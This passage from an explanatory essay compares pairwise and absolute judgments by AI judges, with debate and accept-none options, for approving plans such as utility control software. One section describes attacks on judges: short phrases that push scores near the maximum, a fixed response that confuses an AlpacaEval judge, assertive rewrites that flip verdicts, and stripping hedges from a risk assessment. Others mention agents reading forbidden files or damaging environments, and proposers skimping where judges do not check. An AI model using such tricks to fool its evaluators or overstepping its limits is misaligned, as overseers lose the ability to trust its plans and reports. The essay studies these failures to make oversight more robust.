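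The system compares only some pairs, giving priority to new and highly rated proposals, and it tends to match similar ones. The ranking agent compares top-ranked proposals by simulating a scientific debate over several turns, and lower-ranked proposals in a single turn. A separate agent groups similar proposals and removes duplicates, which should make it harder to win by submitting many copies. Another agent revises the leading proposals, but each revision competes as a separate entry, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

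Gottweis and colleagues tested the ranking on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. They also presented 2,000 pairs of proposals in both orders. With a simple prompt, the older of two Gemini versions tended to favour whichever proposal came second. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias and also improved accuracy in choosing the better of two highly rated ideas. But the accuracy tests used ideas that the researchers could mark as correct or incorrect, which they can't do for most new proposals.

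Across 203 research goals, ratings rose as the system spent more time on a problem. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system produces these ratings itself, so they are not independent evidence of quality. Later proposals also benefit from feedback on earlier matches, so they may be better science, better suited to the ranking agent's preferences, or both.

Human experts gave a more modest result. They ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other AI models for 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system no better or worse than the others would average 2.5.

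The laboratory results are more impressive. Oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked suggestions for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia and chose five to test. Three of the five made leukaemia cells less viable. One of three further drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease also worked. In a project on liver scarring, experts picked three top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. The system's top-ranked explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria also matched a discovery another team had not yet published.

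These tests show that the system can produce proposals worth investigating. They are weaker evidence about the tournament, because an expert selected the drugs from the top of the ranking. Finding out whether the ratings predict success would require testing low-ranked proposals too. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes the quality of a proposal from its physical validation, and describes the leukaemia experiments as evidence for the hypotheses tested, not of clinical benefit. Like any Elo rating, a proposal's rating can't show that it is ready to carry out.

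### How much can a choice tell the proposers?

In the comments on Drexler's post about the open agency model, a reader raised a more basic objection, that choosing among finished plans conveys little information about what the judge wants. A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit, so choosing one plan from N conveys at most log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight plans.

The commenter considered an extreme case in which a judge chooses one of about four billion proposals, roughly the most anyone could read. That choice would convey 32 bits, or four bytes. A proposal for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes, so almost everything in the winning plan must come from the proposer, not from the judge's choice. The commenter suggested repeated feedback instead, where the proposer writes two proposals, asks which is better, uses the answer to write two more, and so on. Four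 billion proposals make two billion pairs, so the judge's answers could convey two billion bits.

The arithmetic is right, but two billion bits is a maximum. A judge who is right 86% of the time conveys at most about 0.42 bits per comparison about which plan is really better, and less if the answer was predictable. A person who compared one pair a minute without sleeping would need about 3,800 years to make two billion comparisons. More realistically, choosing one of 20 proposals conveys at most 4.3 bits, and comparing them in ten successive pairs conveys at most 10. The bigger advantage of feedback is probably that later proposals can build on what the judge liked in earlier ones.

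The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a message matters. If the judge of eight plans may answer "none of these", the maximum rises only from 3 bits to 3.17, but that answer could prevent a serious outage. The judge doesn't have to convey everything through the choice, because the proposers already have a good deal of information, from their training and the utility's request, about what people want.

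The objection is strongest when the proposers have all misunderstood something. If every plan leaves out the old valve, choosing among them can't fix the omission, but an engineer can fix it with one sentence. Co-Scientist allows for this by letting scientists write reviews, change the goal or enter their own ideas, and in Drexler's model people and AI systems also revise plans after the choice. But after enough rounds of feedback, the proposers may learn to save money on the parts of a plan that the judge doesn't check.

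## Are comparisons or absolute judgments more reliable?

Some of the tournament examples assumed, for illustration, that the judge had an 86% chance of picking the better of two plans. Experiments on real judges have had mixed results on whether they do better when comparing options or scoring each one alone, partly because "reliable" can mean different things. A judge can be consistent but wrong, and it can be unaffected by irrelevant details because it also misses relevant ones.

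### Why comparing is often easier than scoring

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same English exam papers to more than a hundred American schools for marking. The marks for one paper ran from about 50 to the high 90s out of 100. Some teachers were much stricter than others, but a strict teacher and a lenient one may still agree about which of two papers is better.

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published a mathematical account of such comparisons in 1927, which he called the law of comparative judgment. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it assumes that a judge sees each item's true score s plus a random error. In Thurstone's version the errors follow a bell curve with a spread σ, and a judge's errors about two items can be related:

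P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and r is the correlation between the judge's errors about the two items. Suppose both spreads are 1 and plan A is truly better than plan B by 1. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the judge prefers A 76% of the time. But a judge in a harsh mood will probably undervalue both plans. If r is 0.75, most of the error cancels and the judge prefers A 92% of the time. The errors don't cancel this way when two engineers each score one plan, because their moods are unrelated.

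People also struggle to make fine distinctions on a scale. In a 1956 review, George Miller described experiments in which listeners learned to name tones by number. They could name about six tones before they began to confuse them, although people can tell far more tones apart when they hear two in a row. A utility that asks its engineers for marks out of 100 may therefore get far fewer than 100 useful levels.

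Some British schools now mark writing by comparison. Teachers pick the better piece in each of a series of pairs, and software fits Bradley-Terry scores to their choices. San Verhavert and colleagues found in 2019 that each piece needs about 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90, where 1 would mean scores free of random error. But Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed in 2015 that if the software keeps pairing work with similar scores, as a Swiss tournament does, the reported reliability can be high even when the judges choose at random.

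Comparison can also make a poor machine marker much more accurate. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small Llama model marked essays by learners of English. Its agreement with the reference grades was 0.021 when it scored each essay on its own and 0.633 when it compared essays, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

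Absolute scores can be very consistent if enough people give them. In the same work, the average of 80 people's fluency ratings had a reliability of 0.979. A standard formula implies that a single rater's reliability would be only about 0.37, and few utilities can ask 80 engineers to read a plan.

Comparing plans removes the effect of a judge's strictness, but setting a pass mark depends on getting the strictness right. Exam boards that mark by comparison therefore mix in work whose grade they already know. The utility could use its older plan in the same way.

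### Judging options together or apart

Seeing two options together can change what people value as well as how precisely they judge it. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one.

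Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. Similarly, a plan might promise that a backup controller will take over within 40 seconds. An engineer who reads only that plan may not know whether this is slow, and may instead be impressed by the tidy diagrams. Seeing a rival plan that takes five seconds makes the slowness obvious.

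Separate evaluation can even produce clear mistakes. In a later experiment, Hsee asked people how much they would pay for sets of crockery. The small set had 24 intact pieces, and the large set had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only the small set offered $33, while people who saw only the large set offered $23. Those who saw both offered slightly more for the large set, which is sensible because they could throw the broken pieces away.

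Comparison can also distort judgment. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who see options side by side exaggerate how much the differences will matter later, when they live with only one of them. A utility might pay much more for a controller that takes over in five seconds instead of six, even if the utility's pumps can coast for a minute.

### How style distracts AI judges

AI judges may also give too much weight to a difference because a side-by-side comparison puts it in front of them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. They first recorded which answer each judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, long-winded or flattering style, with instructions not to change facts or correct mistakes. They counted a flip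 if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

They also tested whether judges could recognise equal quality. The answers they used followed every formatting instruction in the request, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and differed only in style. Judges could declare a tie in a comparison, and identical scores counted as a tie in absolute scoring.

| Judge | Flips, pairwise | Flips, absolute | Ties on equal answers, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, absolute |
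|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Verdicts flipped in about 35% of comparisons, against 9% with absolute scores. The large judges were no harder to distract than the small ones, and all three styles worked about equally well. When Tripathi and colleagues made the three lowest-ranked chatbots' answers more assertive, the chatbots climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores. A proposer could make a plan more assertive in the same way by removing every "probably" from its risk assessment.

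Irrelevant features can affect absolute scores as well as comparisons. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1, choose between a right and a wrong answer in different languages. When the question was in English, most models leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was right. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower absolute scores to text in less common languages.

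### Why a tie can be a mistake

A judge that gave every answer a 7 would do brilliantly in the tests in that table. It would never flip, and it would declare a tie on 100% of the equal answers. It would also be useless, because it would give a 7 to a plan that flooded the control room. The ties show that style had little effect on the scores. They don't show that the judge would notice a real difference, because the answers in the tie test had none. The flip test doesn't measure accuracy either, as Tripathi and colleagues point out, since nobody checked whether the judge's original preference was right. (The tie rates also depend on rounding, presumably, because the researchers calculated each score as a weighted average, and such averages are hardly ever identical.)

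Tripathi and colleagues ran one test of accuracy, which supports their case better than the ties do. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually found the better answer. When the worse answer was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, while absolute scores stayed about as accurate. But a judge can easily check formatting instructions, such as the number of paragraphs, without seeing a second answer. The weakness of a 40-second backup may be hard to see without another plan for comparison.

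On ordinary chatbot answers, a judge giving absolute scores misses many differences that it detects when comparing the answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both ways. With ties counted as half right, its scores agreed with the reference preference 60.5% of the time and its comparisons 80.6%. On pairs it had wrongly scored as ties, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. That figure was 66.3% when the answers were close in quality and 94.1% when they were far apart.

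Those results slightly overstate comparison's advantage, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test, the judge had to choose the best of four answers, and the study accounted for how much text each method used. Comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

Some of the missing information is in the judge's probabilities. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose it gives plan A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and plan B a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. Both plans get an 8 if the model writes the more likely number, but if the software averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, A gets 8.4 and B gets 8.1.

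Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of pairs in one test. On those pairs, comparing the averages of its score distributions identified the better answer 72% of the time. The ties were therefore often due to detail lost in the written scores rather than to equally good answers.

Other researchers push the judge to make finer distinctions. In *You're Hired* (2026), an AI interviewer gave ten candidate models 9 or 9.5 out of 10 each, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The researchers then showed it the answers side by side and told it not to give identical scores unless the answers were indistinguishable. This spreads the scores out, but a judge told to look for differences may base its scores on ones that don't matter.

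Comparisons can also hide differences if the judge often declares ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two passages better answered a search query. When the models named a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time, but they often declared a tie between a good passage and a bad one. So although Tripathi and colleagues' comparisons produced almost no ties, other pairwise comparisons can produce many.

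The evidence on small judges is contradictory. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with comparisons, but that smaller models often did better with absolute scores. On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter judge Prometheus 2 was right 81.6% of the time when it scored answers separately, and at most 75.4% when it picked the better of two. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports the opposite for judgments of reasoning. Small models were close to guessing when they judged one argument and steadier when they compared two. Both findings may be right, because the tasks were different and Wang and colleagues got their best results by averaging probabilities. A utility would have to test its own judge on plans.

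### Asking the same judge again

A judge that gives different verdicts on the same input is unreliable in a more basic way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 29 tasks in areas such as coding, writing and ethics, with two responses to each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons disagreed with its own most common verdict. About half the tasks had almost no disagreement, but 28% had a rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because judges could also call a tie. These figures understate how often two readings of the same pair by the same judge would differ. For example, if a judge splits 86 to 14 on a pair, two separate readings will disagree about 24% of the time.

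More surprisingly, Yagubyan claims that comparisons produced winners where there was no real difference. The two responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the differences were not statistically significant overall.

That conclusion goes too far. The tests compared the two models' responses across all 29 tasks together, and two models can be equal overall even if one is better at coding and the other at ethics. Yagubyan gives the random variation in a single score as about 0.6 points. With 50 scores for each response, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. The observed gaps were two to four times as large, so at least some of the comparisons were probably detecting a small but real difference, which may or may not have been worth detecting.

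Repeating the comparison helps more for some pairs than others. A single vote matched the majority of all 50 votes 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable tasks, 15 votes were needed to reach 90%, and the hardest pairs had not reached 95% even with 50. One would expect this when a judge has only a slight preference. If the judge favours plan A 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes will pick A only about 75% of the time.

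The absolute scores were noisy too. Yagubyan estimates a margin of error of 1.2 points either way for a single score, and attributes nearly 45% of the variation in scores to the judge instead of the responses. If the utility set a pass mark of 8, a plan that deserved 7.4 would pass on a single reading about 16% of the time. Removing the deliberate randomness from the judges' output lowered the flip rate in comparisons to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so even a verdict that is the same every time may depend on how the instructions happen to be worded.

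The study has one author and used only two small judges, both from one company, on only 29 tasks. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good responses that were close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. GPT-4o-mini favoured the response labelled A on 21 tasks, which Yagubyan treats as a preference for whichever response comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had written those responses, and Yagubyan concedes that it may have preferred its own work.

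### Attacks on scores

Besides sounding confident, a proposer could raise its score by adding a phrase that exploits a flaw in the judge. In 2024, Vyas Raina, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales of the University of Cambridge found phrases of only a few words that could push a judge's scores close to the maximum when added to any text, regardless of its quality. They developed the phrases on a small model, and the same phrases could also work on larger ones. Comparisons were much harder to attack in this way than absolute scores.

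The two studies used different manipulations, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Tripathi and colleagues. An assertive style gives a judge comparing two answers a difference to notice. The Cambridge phrases push the judge towards a particular number, which they can do without making one text look better than another. In a comparison, the phrase also has to work whether the text comes first or second.

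Comparisons are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. Also in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues gave the same response to every question on AlpacaEval. The response ignored the question and was designed to confuse the judge about the format of its instructions. Its win rate was 86.5% after the test's correction for length. A utility might install a plan that consisted of similar formatting tricks if only an AI judge had read it.

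Absolute scoring is more vulnerable than comparison when several proposers learn the same trick for raising scores. If plans A, B and C all contain a phrase that adds three points to any score, the additions cancel in a comparison and the best plan still wins. With a pass mark, the extra points may be enough for all three to pass.

A score can also drift without any attack. If a company updates the model behind the judge and the new version scores plans half a point higher, its comparisons may be as accurate as before. But a plan that scored 7.6 last month would now score 8.1 and pass, although neither the plan nor the utility's standard has changed.

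### Code, agent actions and exam answers

Software changes resemble plans more than chatbot answers do, because someone can carry them out and see whether they work. In *V₁*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight possible fixes for each of 300 real software problems and then choose one. The model had to choose using only the problem description and the proposed code changes, without running anything.

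| How the model chose a fix | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Took the first fix | 26.3% |
| Scored each fix alone | 28.3% |
| Compared fixes in pairs | 33.3% |

Choosing by score was barely better than taking the first fix. On a set of programming puzzles, Singh and colleagues found that a smaller judge often gave most solutions full marks. In one case it gave 12 of 16 solutions 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow to pass the tests. Comparing solutions revealed the difference in speed. However, the judge rated both solutions out of ten side by side, and wider gaps in ratings counted for more, so these were not pure comparisons.

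Of the 300 problems, comparison solved 15 more than scoring did, but the fix it selected still failed on two thirds. For some of those failures, probably none of the eight fixes worked.

The pattern is similar when judges assess records of what an agent did. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two AI judges assessed descriptions of a simulated lander's behaviour, and both were more accurate when they compared than when they scored. The stronger judge was better than the weaker one at ranking but worse at scoring, because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half the pairs it scored were tied. Such scores might still separate safe landings from crashes well, even though they rank landings poorly. When one of the landers had crashed, the judges' rankings were essentially perfect.

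Many decisions about agents have no second option to compare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell when a coding agent had overstepped its limits. Three people labelled each of 200 cases, and judges including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave their own yes-or-no verdicts. The judges agreed strongly with people about whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have, damaged its working environment or used up too many resources. They found it harder to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking every action through a long record. Approving a long plan may be hard for the same reason.

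Training on comparisons can help a judge make such decisions even if it never compares options when deployed. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge that decides whether an agent's next step may go ahead. Adding pairs to its training raised its score on a standard measure of accuracy by 2.5 points to 90.4, which was 11.8 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash scored without special training. Separate reviews can also support comparisons, as in *AgentLens* (2026), whose judge compares two coding agents mainly on the basis of a review of each.

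More recent judges still make large errors when they score difficult work. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the official solutions and marking schemes and asked them to mark 224 real exam answers by high-school students. The table shows how often a judge's mark differed from the expert's by at least two. The last column is for AI-written answers to the same problems.

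| Judge | Student answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker, who checked 50 of the student answers, never differed from the expert by two marks. The judges did better on AI-written work, which is encouraging for a utility where AI systems propose the plans. But when Mao and colleagues examined Gemini's large errors, they found that it often gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there or overlooked gaps in the logic. Newer, stronger models may mark better, but a judge that makes these errors is a poor safeguard against an incomplete plan.

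*Before the Action* (2026) found that AI judges were similarly generous when they scored hypotheses in fields from science to computer operations. In the scientific fields, between 95% and 98% of the scores were at least 4 out of 5, so a pass mark of 4 would reject almost nothing. Direct comparisons separated the systems more clearly than the scores did and sometimes ranked them quite differently.

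All these tasks differ from approving a plan, where there is no test or marking scheme to show whether the judge was right.

### Which errors matter when approving a plan

Comparisons are more likely to reward an irrelevant difference, while absolute judgments are more likely to miss a real difference or put the pass mark in the wrong place. How serious each error is depends on the decision. Suppose the utility is choosing between plan D, which has a 0.5% chance of an outage, and another plan with a 0.7% chance. If the judge prefers the worse plan because of its confident style, the utility's risk rises by 0.2 percentage points but stays within its 1% limit. If a lenient judge passes plan A, the risk exceeds the limit by 3 percentage points.

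Style does more damage when only one plan is acceptable. If D is compared with A, and A's proposer writes more confidently, a judge swayed by that confidence may reject D, the only plan the utility should install. An accurate absolute judgment of A would still stop the utility from carrying it out.

Leniency is therefore the most serious error in approving a plan, and repeated votes don't correct it. If a judge overlooks missing backup systems and passes such plans nine times in ten, a majority of 11 readings will pass them more than 99.9% of the time. If a harsh judge rejects D, the old software keeps running.

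Some evidence suggests that a badly placed pass mark can be corrected. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) checked both methods against people's scores for research papers. Comparison's advantage disappeared once the study adjusted for how generous each method was. Absolute judgments could order the papers about as well, but their scores were too high or too low overall. To make this correction, a utility would need plans whose quality it already knew, including some bad ones, and it may have only a handful.

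A judge's agreement with reference scores across different tasks is of little use for choosing between plans but more valuable for approving one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The judge was better at recognising prompts on which all the responses were poor than at finding the best response to any one of them. The study treats the higher figure as misleading, which is right for choosing a response. But a utility with three unacceptable plans needs a judge that can recognise that all three are bad, even if it can't identify the least bad one.

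## What changes when the judge may accept none of the plans?

A judge who may accept none of the plans can reject all three if they are all too risky. The judge's refusals also provide a zero point for Bradley-Terry scores, which otherwise only measure plans relative to each other.

### How rejection supplies a zero

Rho and Lee treat "none" as one more item on the list and fix its score at 0. They borrow the idea from economics, where a shopper who leaves without buying anything has chosen the "outside option". As before, the judge sees each option's true score plus a random error and picks whichever looks highest. With n plans, the chance of picking plan i is

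P(i) = exp(s_i) / (1 + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

and the chance of rejecting them all is

P(none) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The 1 is exp(0), because the option "none" has a score of 0. Suppose plans A, B and C score −1, −1.5 and −2. Their exponentials are about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14, which add up to 0.73, so the judge rejects all three with probability 1/(1 + 0.73), or about 58%.

| Verdict | Forced choice | Accept-none option | Accept-none option, all scores 3 higher |
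|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 51% | 21% | 47% |
| Plan B | 31% | 13% | 29% |
| Plan C | 19% | 8% | 17% |
| None | – | 58% | 6% |

Under a forced choice, adding 3 to every score changes nothing, and A still wins 51% of the time. With the accept-none option, the same change cuts the rejection rate from 58% to 6%. Anyone who knows how often judges choose each option can therefore recover the actual scores, not just the gaps between them:

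s_i = ln(P(i) / P(none))

The judge would accept a plan with a score above zero more often than not if it were the only plan on offer. Plan A, at −1, would be accepted 27% of the time on its own. A single noisy judge rejects all three unacceptable plans 58% of the time and approves one of them the other 42%. A utility that has estimated the scores from many judgments can avoid such approvals by refusing every plan that scores below zero.

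The formula assumes that the judge's errors about different plans are unrelated. Suppose the three plans are nearly identical and each scores −1. The formula gives a 48% chance that the judge rejects them all, but a judge who treats them as one plan should reject it 73% of the time. Fitting the formula to that judge's choices would give each plan a score of about −2.1 instead of −1. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for their purpose but concede that similar options need a more complicated model.

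The zero also depends on which answers the developer keeps and what annotators are told. If a developer throws away half of the "none" answers to balance a dataset, every score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, and a plan at −0.5 appears to pass. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2-Preference, told annotators to reserve "Neither response is valid" for egregious failures. If both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error, annotators had to pick a winner. A zero estimated from those answers would fall between terrible and mediocre responses, far too low for pump software.

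Even a well-defined zero can be hard to estimate. When Rho and Lee's reward model picked the best of 32 film reviews, 54% of its unacceptable picks scored above zero.

### What happens after "none"

Suppose plan A has a 4% chance of a serious outage, and the judge wants the lowest risk. Rejecting A could mean keeping the old controller, with a 6% risk over the same period, requesting a new round of proposals, with a 3% risk including the wait, or having the utility's own engineers write a plan, with a 5% risk because they would need longer. The judge should reject A if "none" means a new round and accept it otherwise. Because the form omits what happens after a rejection, three engineers who agree on every number could vote differently, and pooling their votes would produce a zero point that matches none of the three outcomes.

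The judge could also take "none" to mean that no plan meets the 1% limit. Then A fails regardless of what would follow its rejection, and someone else has to decide what to do about the old controller. This is strictly an absolute judgment. Choosing between A and the likely result of rejecting it is a comparison with an option that isn't on the list. Either question may be worth asking, but the judge needs to know which one to answer.

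A bad fallback also weakens the judge's position. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which people can only accept or reject an official's proposed budget. The worse the budget that takes effect after a "no", the more the official can ask for. Similarly, a proposer who knows that the old controller is failing can offer a riskier plan and still expect approval. The utility might get safer proposals by having its engineers prepare a decent plan, even if it never carries that plan out.

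### Three reasons for not choosing a plan

A judge who declines to name a winner may have reached any of these verdicts:

| Verdict | What the judge has found | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| No plan is acceptable | Every plan fails the threshold | Explain the faults and ask for new plans |
| The judge can't tell | The evidence is too weak | Run tests, consult an expert or continue the debate |
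| The plans are equally good | No difference that matters | Choose either, if both meet the threshold |

Two plans can be equally good and both unacceptable. If both have a 4% risk and that is too high, a judge who reports only a tie leaves out the more important fact that neither plan is acceptable.

Rating systems often record a draw whether voters liked both answers or disliked both. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of contests ended in a draw. Standard rating systems treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, predictions of later results, including draws, improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were more common on very easy questions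 but had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. Because the study treats all draws as one category, it can't show how often voters disliked both answers.

Identical scores can be just as misleading. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested language models on questions that divide people, and counted equal scores for the two sides as neutrality. In a side experiment, GPT-4o scored one-word answers to personal moral dilemmas out of ten. It gave both sides the same score 97% of the time, but 592 of the 600 scores were 1 out of 10. Radharapu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o rated both answers as terrible because they were so short.

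### Admitting ignorance in a debate

In the debate game, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits they can't tell, provided the debater can defend the admission. In the vacation example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that holds up even against Alaskan advantages that the traveller finds hard to compare with it.

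Another example is a debate about who would win a board game, with a limit of 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long for the debate to settle the question. The two then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, Alice's plea of ignorance was unjustified.

The same test works for some claims about plans. Suppose Alice says that nobody can know whether plan A meets the 1% limit, because the software has never run through a winter. Bob can reply that a known valve fault carries a 2% risk by itself, so the plan exceeds the limit however the software performs in winter. But if the known faults added up to only 0.3%, Alice's point would stand, because winter could still push the total over the limit.

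Irving and colleagues warn that pleading ignorance could be too strong or too weak a strategy in debate. If the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything, debate is useless, but people would notice. They might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent can't win by saying so. This second failure is more dangerous for plans. Irving and colleagues write that successful lies could be disastrous, while honest ignorance is fine.

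Michael and colleagues let their judges express doubt directly. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could either stop or continue. The score for a debate was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50–50 scores −1. Claiming 95% confidence scores −0.07 if the judge is right and −4.32 if wrong. A judge who is really 60% sure will average −0.97 by admitting it and −1.77 by claiming 95%, so it pays to be honest.

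The judges didn't always use this freedom well. Their scores averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.20 in debates between AI systems and −1.24 when they questioned a single human consultant. In the last two cases, they would have scored better by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping there. They were right more often than not, but their confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds outweighed what they gained. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in those debates came after a single round, when the judge could have asked for another.

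In a talk about this research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman explains that a judge may answer 50–50 even when one debater has clearly argued better, because that debater may have answered every objection without making a full case. Bowman accepts that many debates will end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts that judges do reach are reliable. In this experiment, however, judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Letting judges withhold a verdict suits plans well, because the proposer of plan A may win every exchange with the proposer of plan B without showing that A is safe.

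Letting the judge abstain makes it harder for a dishonest debater to win, because the judge must find the dishonest case convincing in its own right, not just better argued than the honest one. But the honest debater has to meet the same standard and will sometimes fail to get a correct answer accepted. That tradeoff may be acceptable if honesty already has an advantage in debate. It is less clearly worthwhile when the debates only serve to train a model and no single verdict does much harm, since average accuracy then matters more than the occasional bad mistake.

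A utility has to either install the software or not, even when the judge is only 50% sure that a plan is acceptable. How sure the judge should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If installing an unacceptable plan does 19 times as much harm as refusing an acceptable one, the judge should approve a plan only when at least 95% sure that it is acceptable. Given how often the judges in the experiment were wrong at that level of confidence, the utility should probably require more than 95%.

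### Do judges use the option?

Much depends on whether anyone offers it. Radharapu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions from nine datasets, both with a neutral answer among the listed options and without one. The table shows how often it stayed neutral on five of them:

| Type of question | Neutral answer offered | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | 97% | 89% |
| Political and social controversies | 94% | 78% |
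| Questions with conflicting evidence online | 85% | 31% |
| Personal moral dilemmas | 73% | 21% |
| Who or what caused an event | 22% | 3% |

On questions of taste, GPT-4o was usually neutral even when the neutral answer wasn't listed as an option. On moral dilemmas, it gave the neutral answer more than three times as often when that answer was listed. On questions about causes, it usually took a side even when the neutral answer was listed.

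Models were much less likely to stay neutral as judges. Llama 3.1 70B called 94% of the questions of taste debatable when it answered them itself. When it compared written arguments for the two sides, it declared a tie less than 1% of the time on every dataset, even though the instructions allowed one. These results may be consistent, since one argument can be better written even if the question has no answer. But a utility that asks such a judge to compare plans can't rely on it to report that neither is better. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-question conversations, and those ties included cases where both answers were poor.

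Staying neutral on a divisive question is different from rejecting every option. Some multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring whether models can reject every option. In 2025, Eva Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option in existing exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Language models' accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on a set of Spanish university entrance questions, with losses for individual models ranging from 10% to 93%. In the same year, Suhana Bedi and colleagues made the same change to 68 medical questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost about 9 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost about 38.

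Some of these losses have causes other than reluctance to reject. A model that has memorised the original answer will do badly when that answer is missing, and ruling out every option is harder than recognising a correct one. Newer models may do much better, since DeepSeek-R1 lost so little. But a judge of plans still faces the harder task, because it has to find a fault in each plan before rejecting them all.

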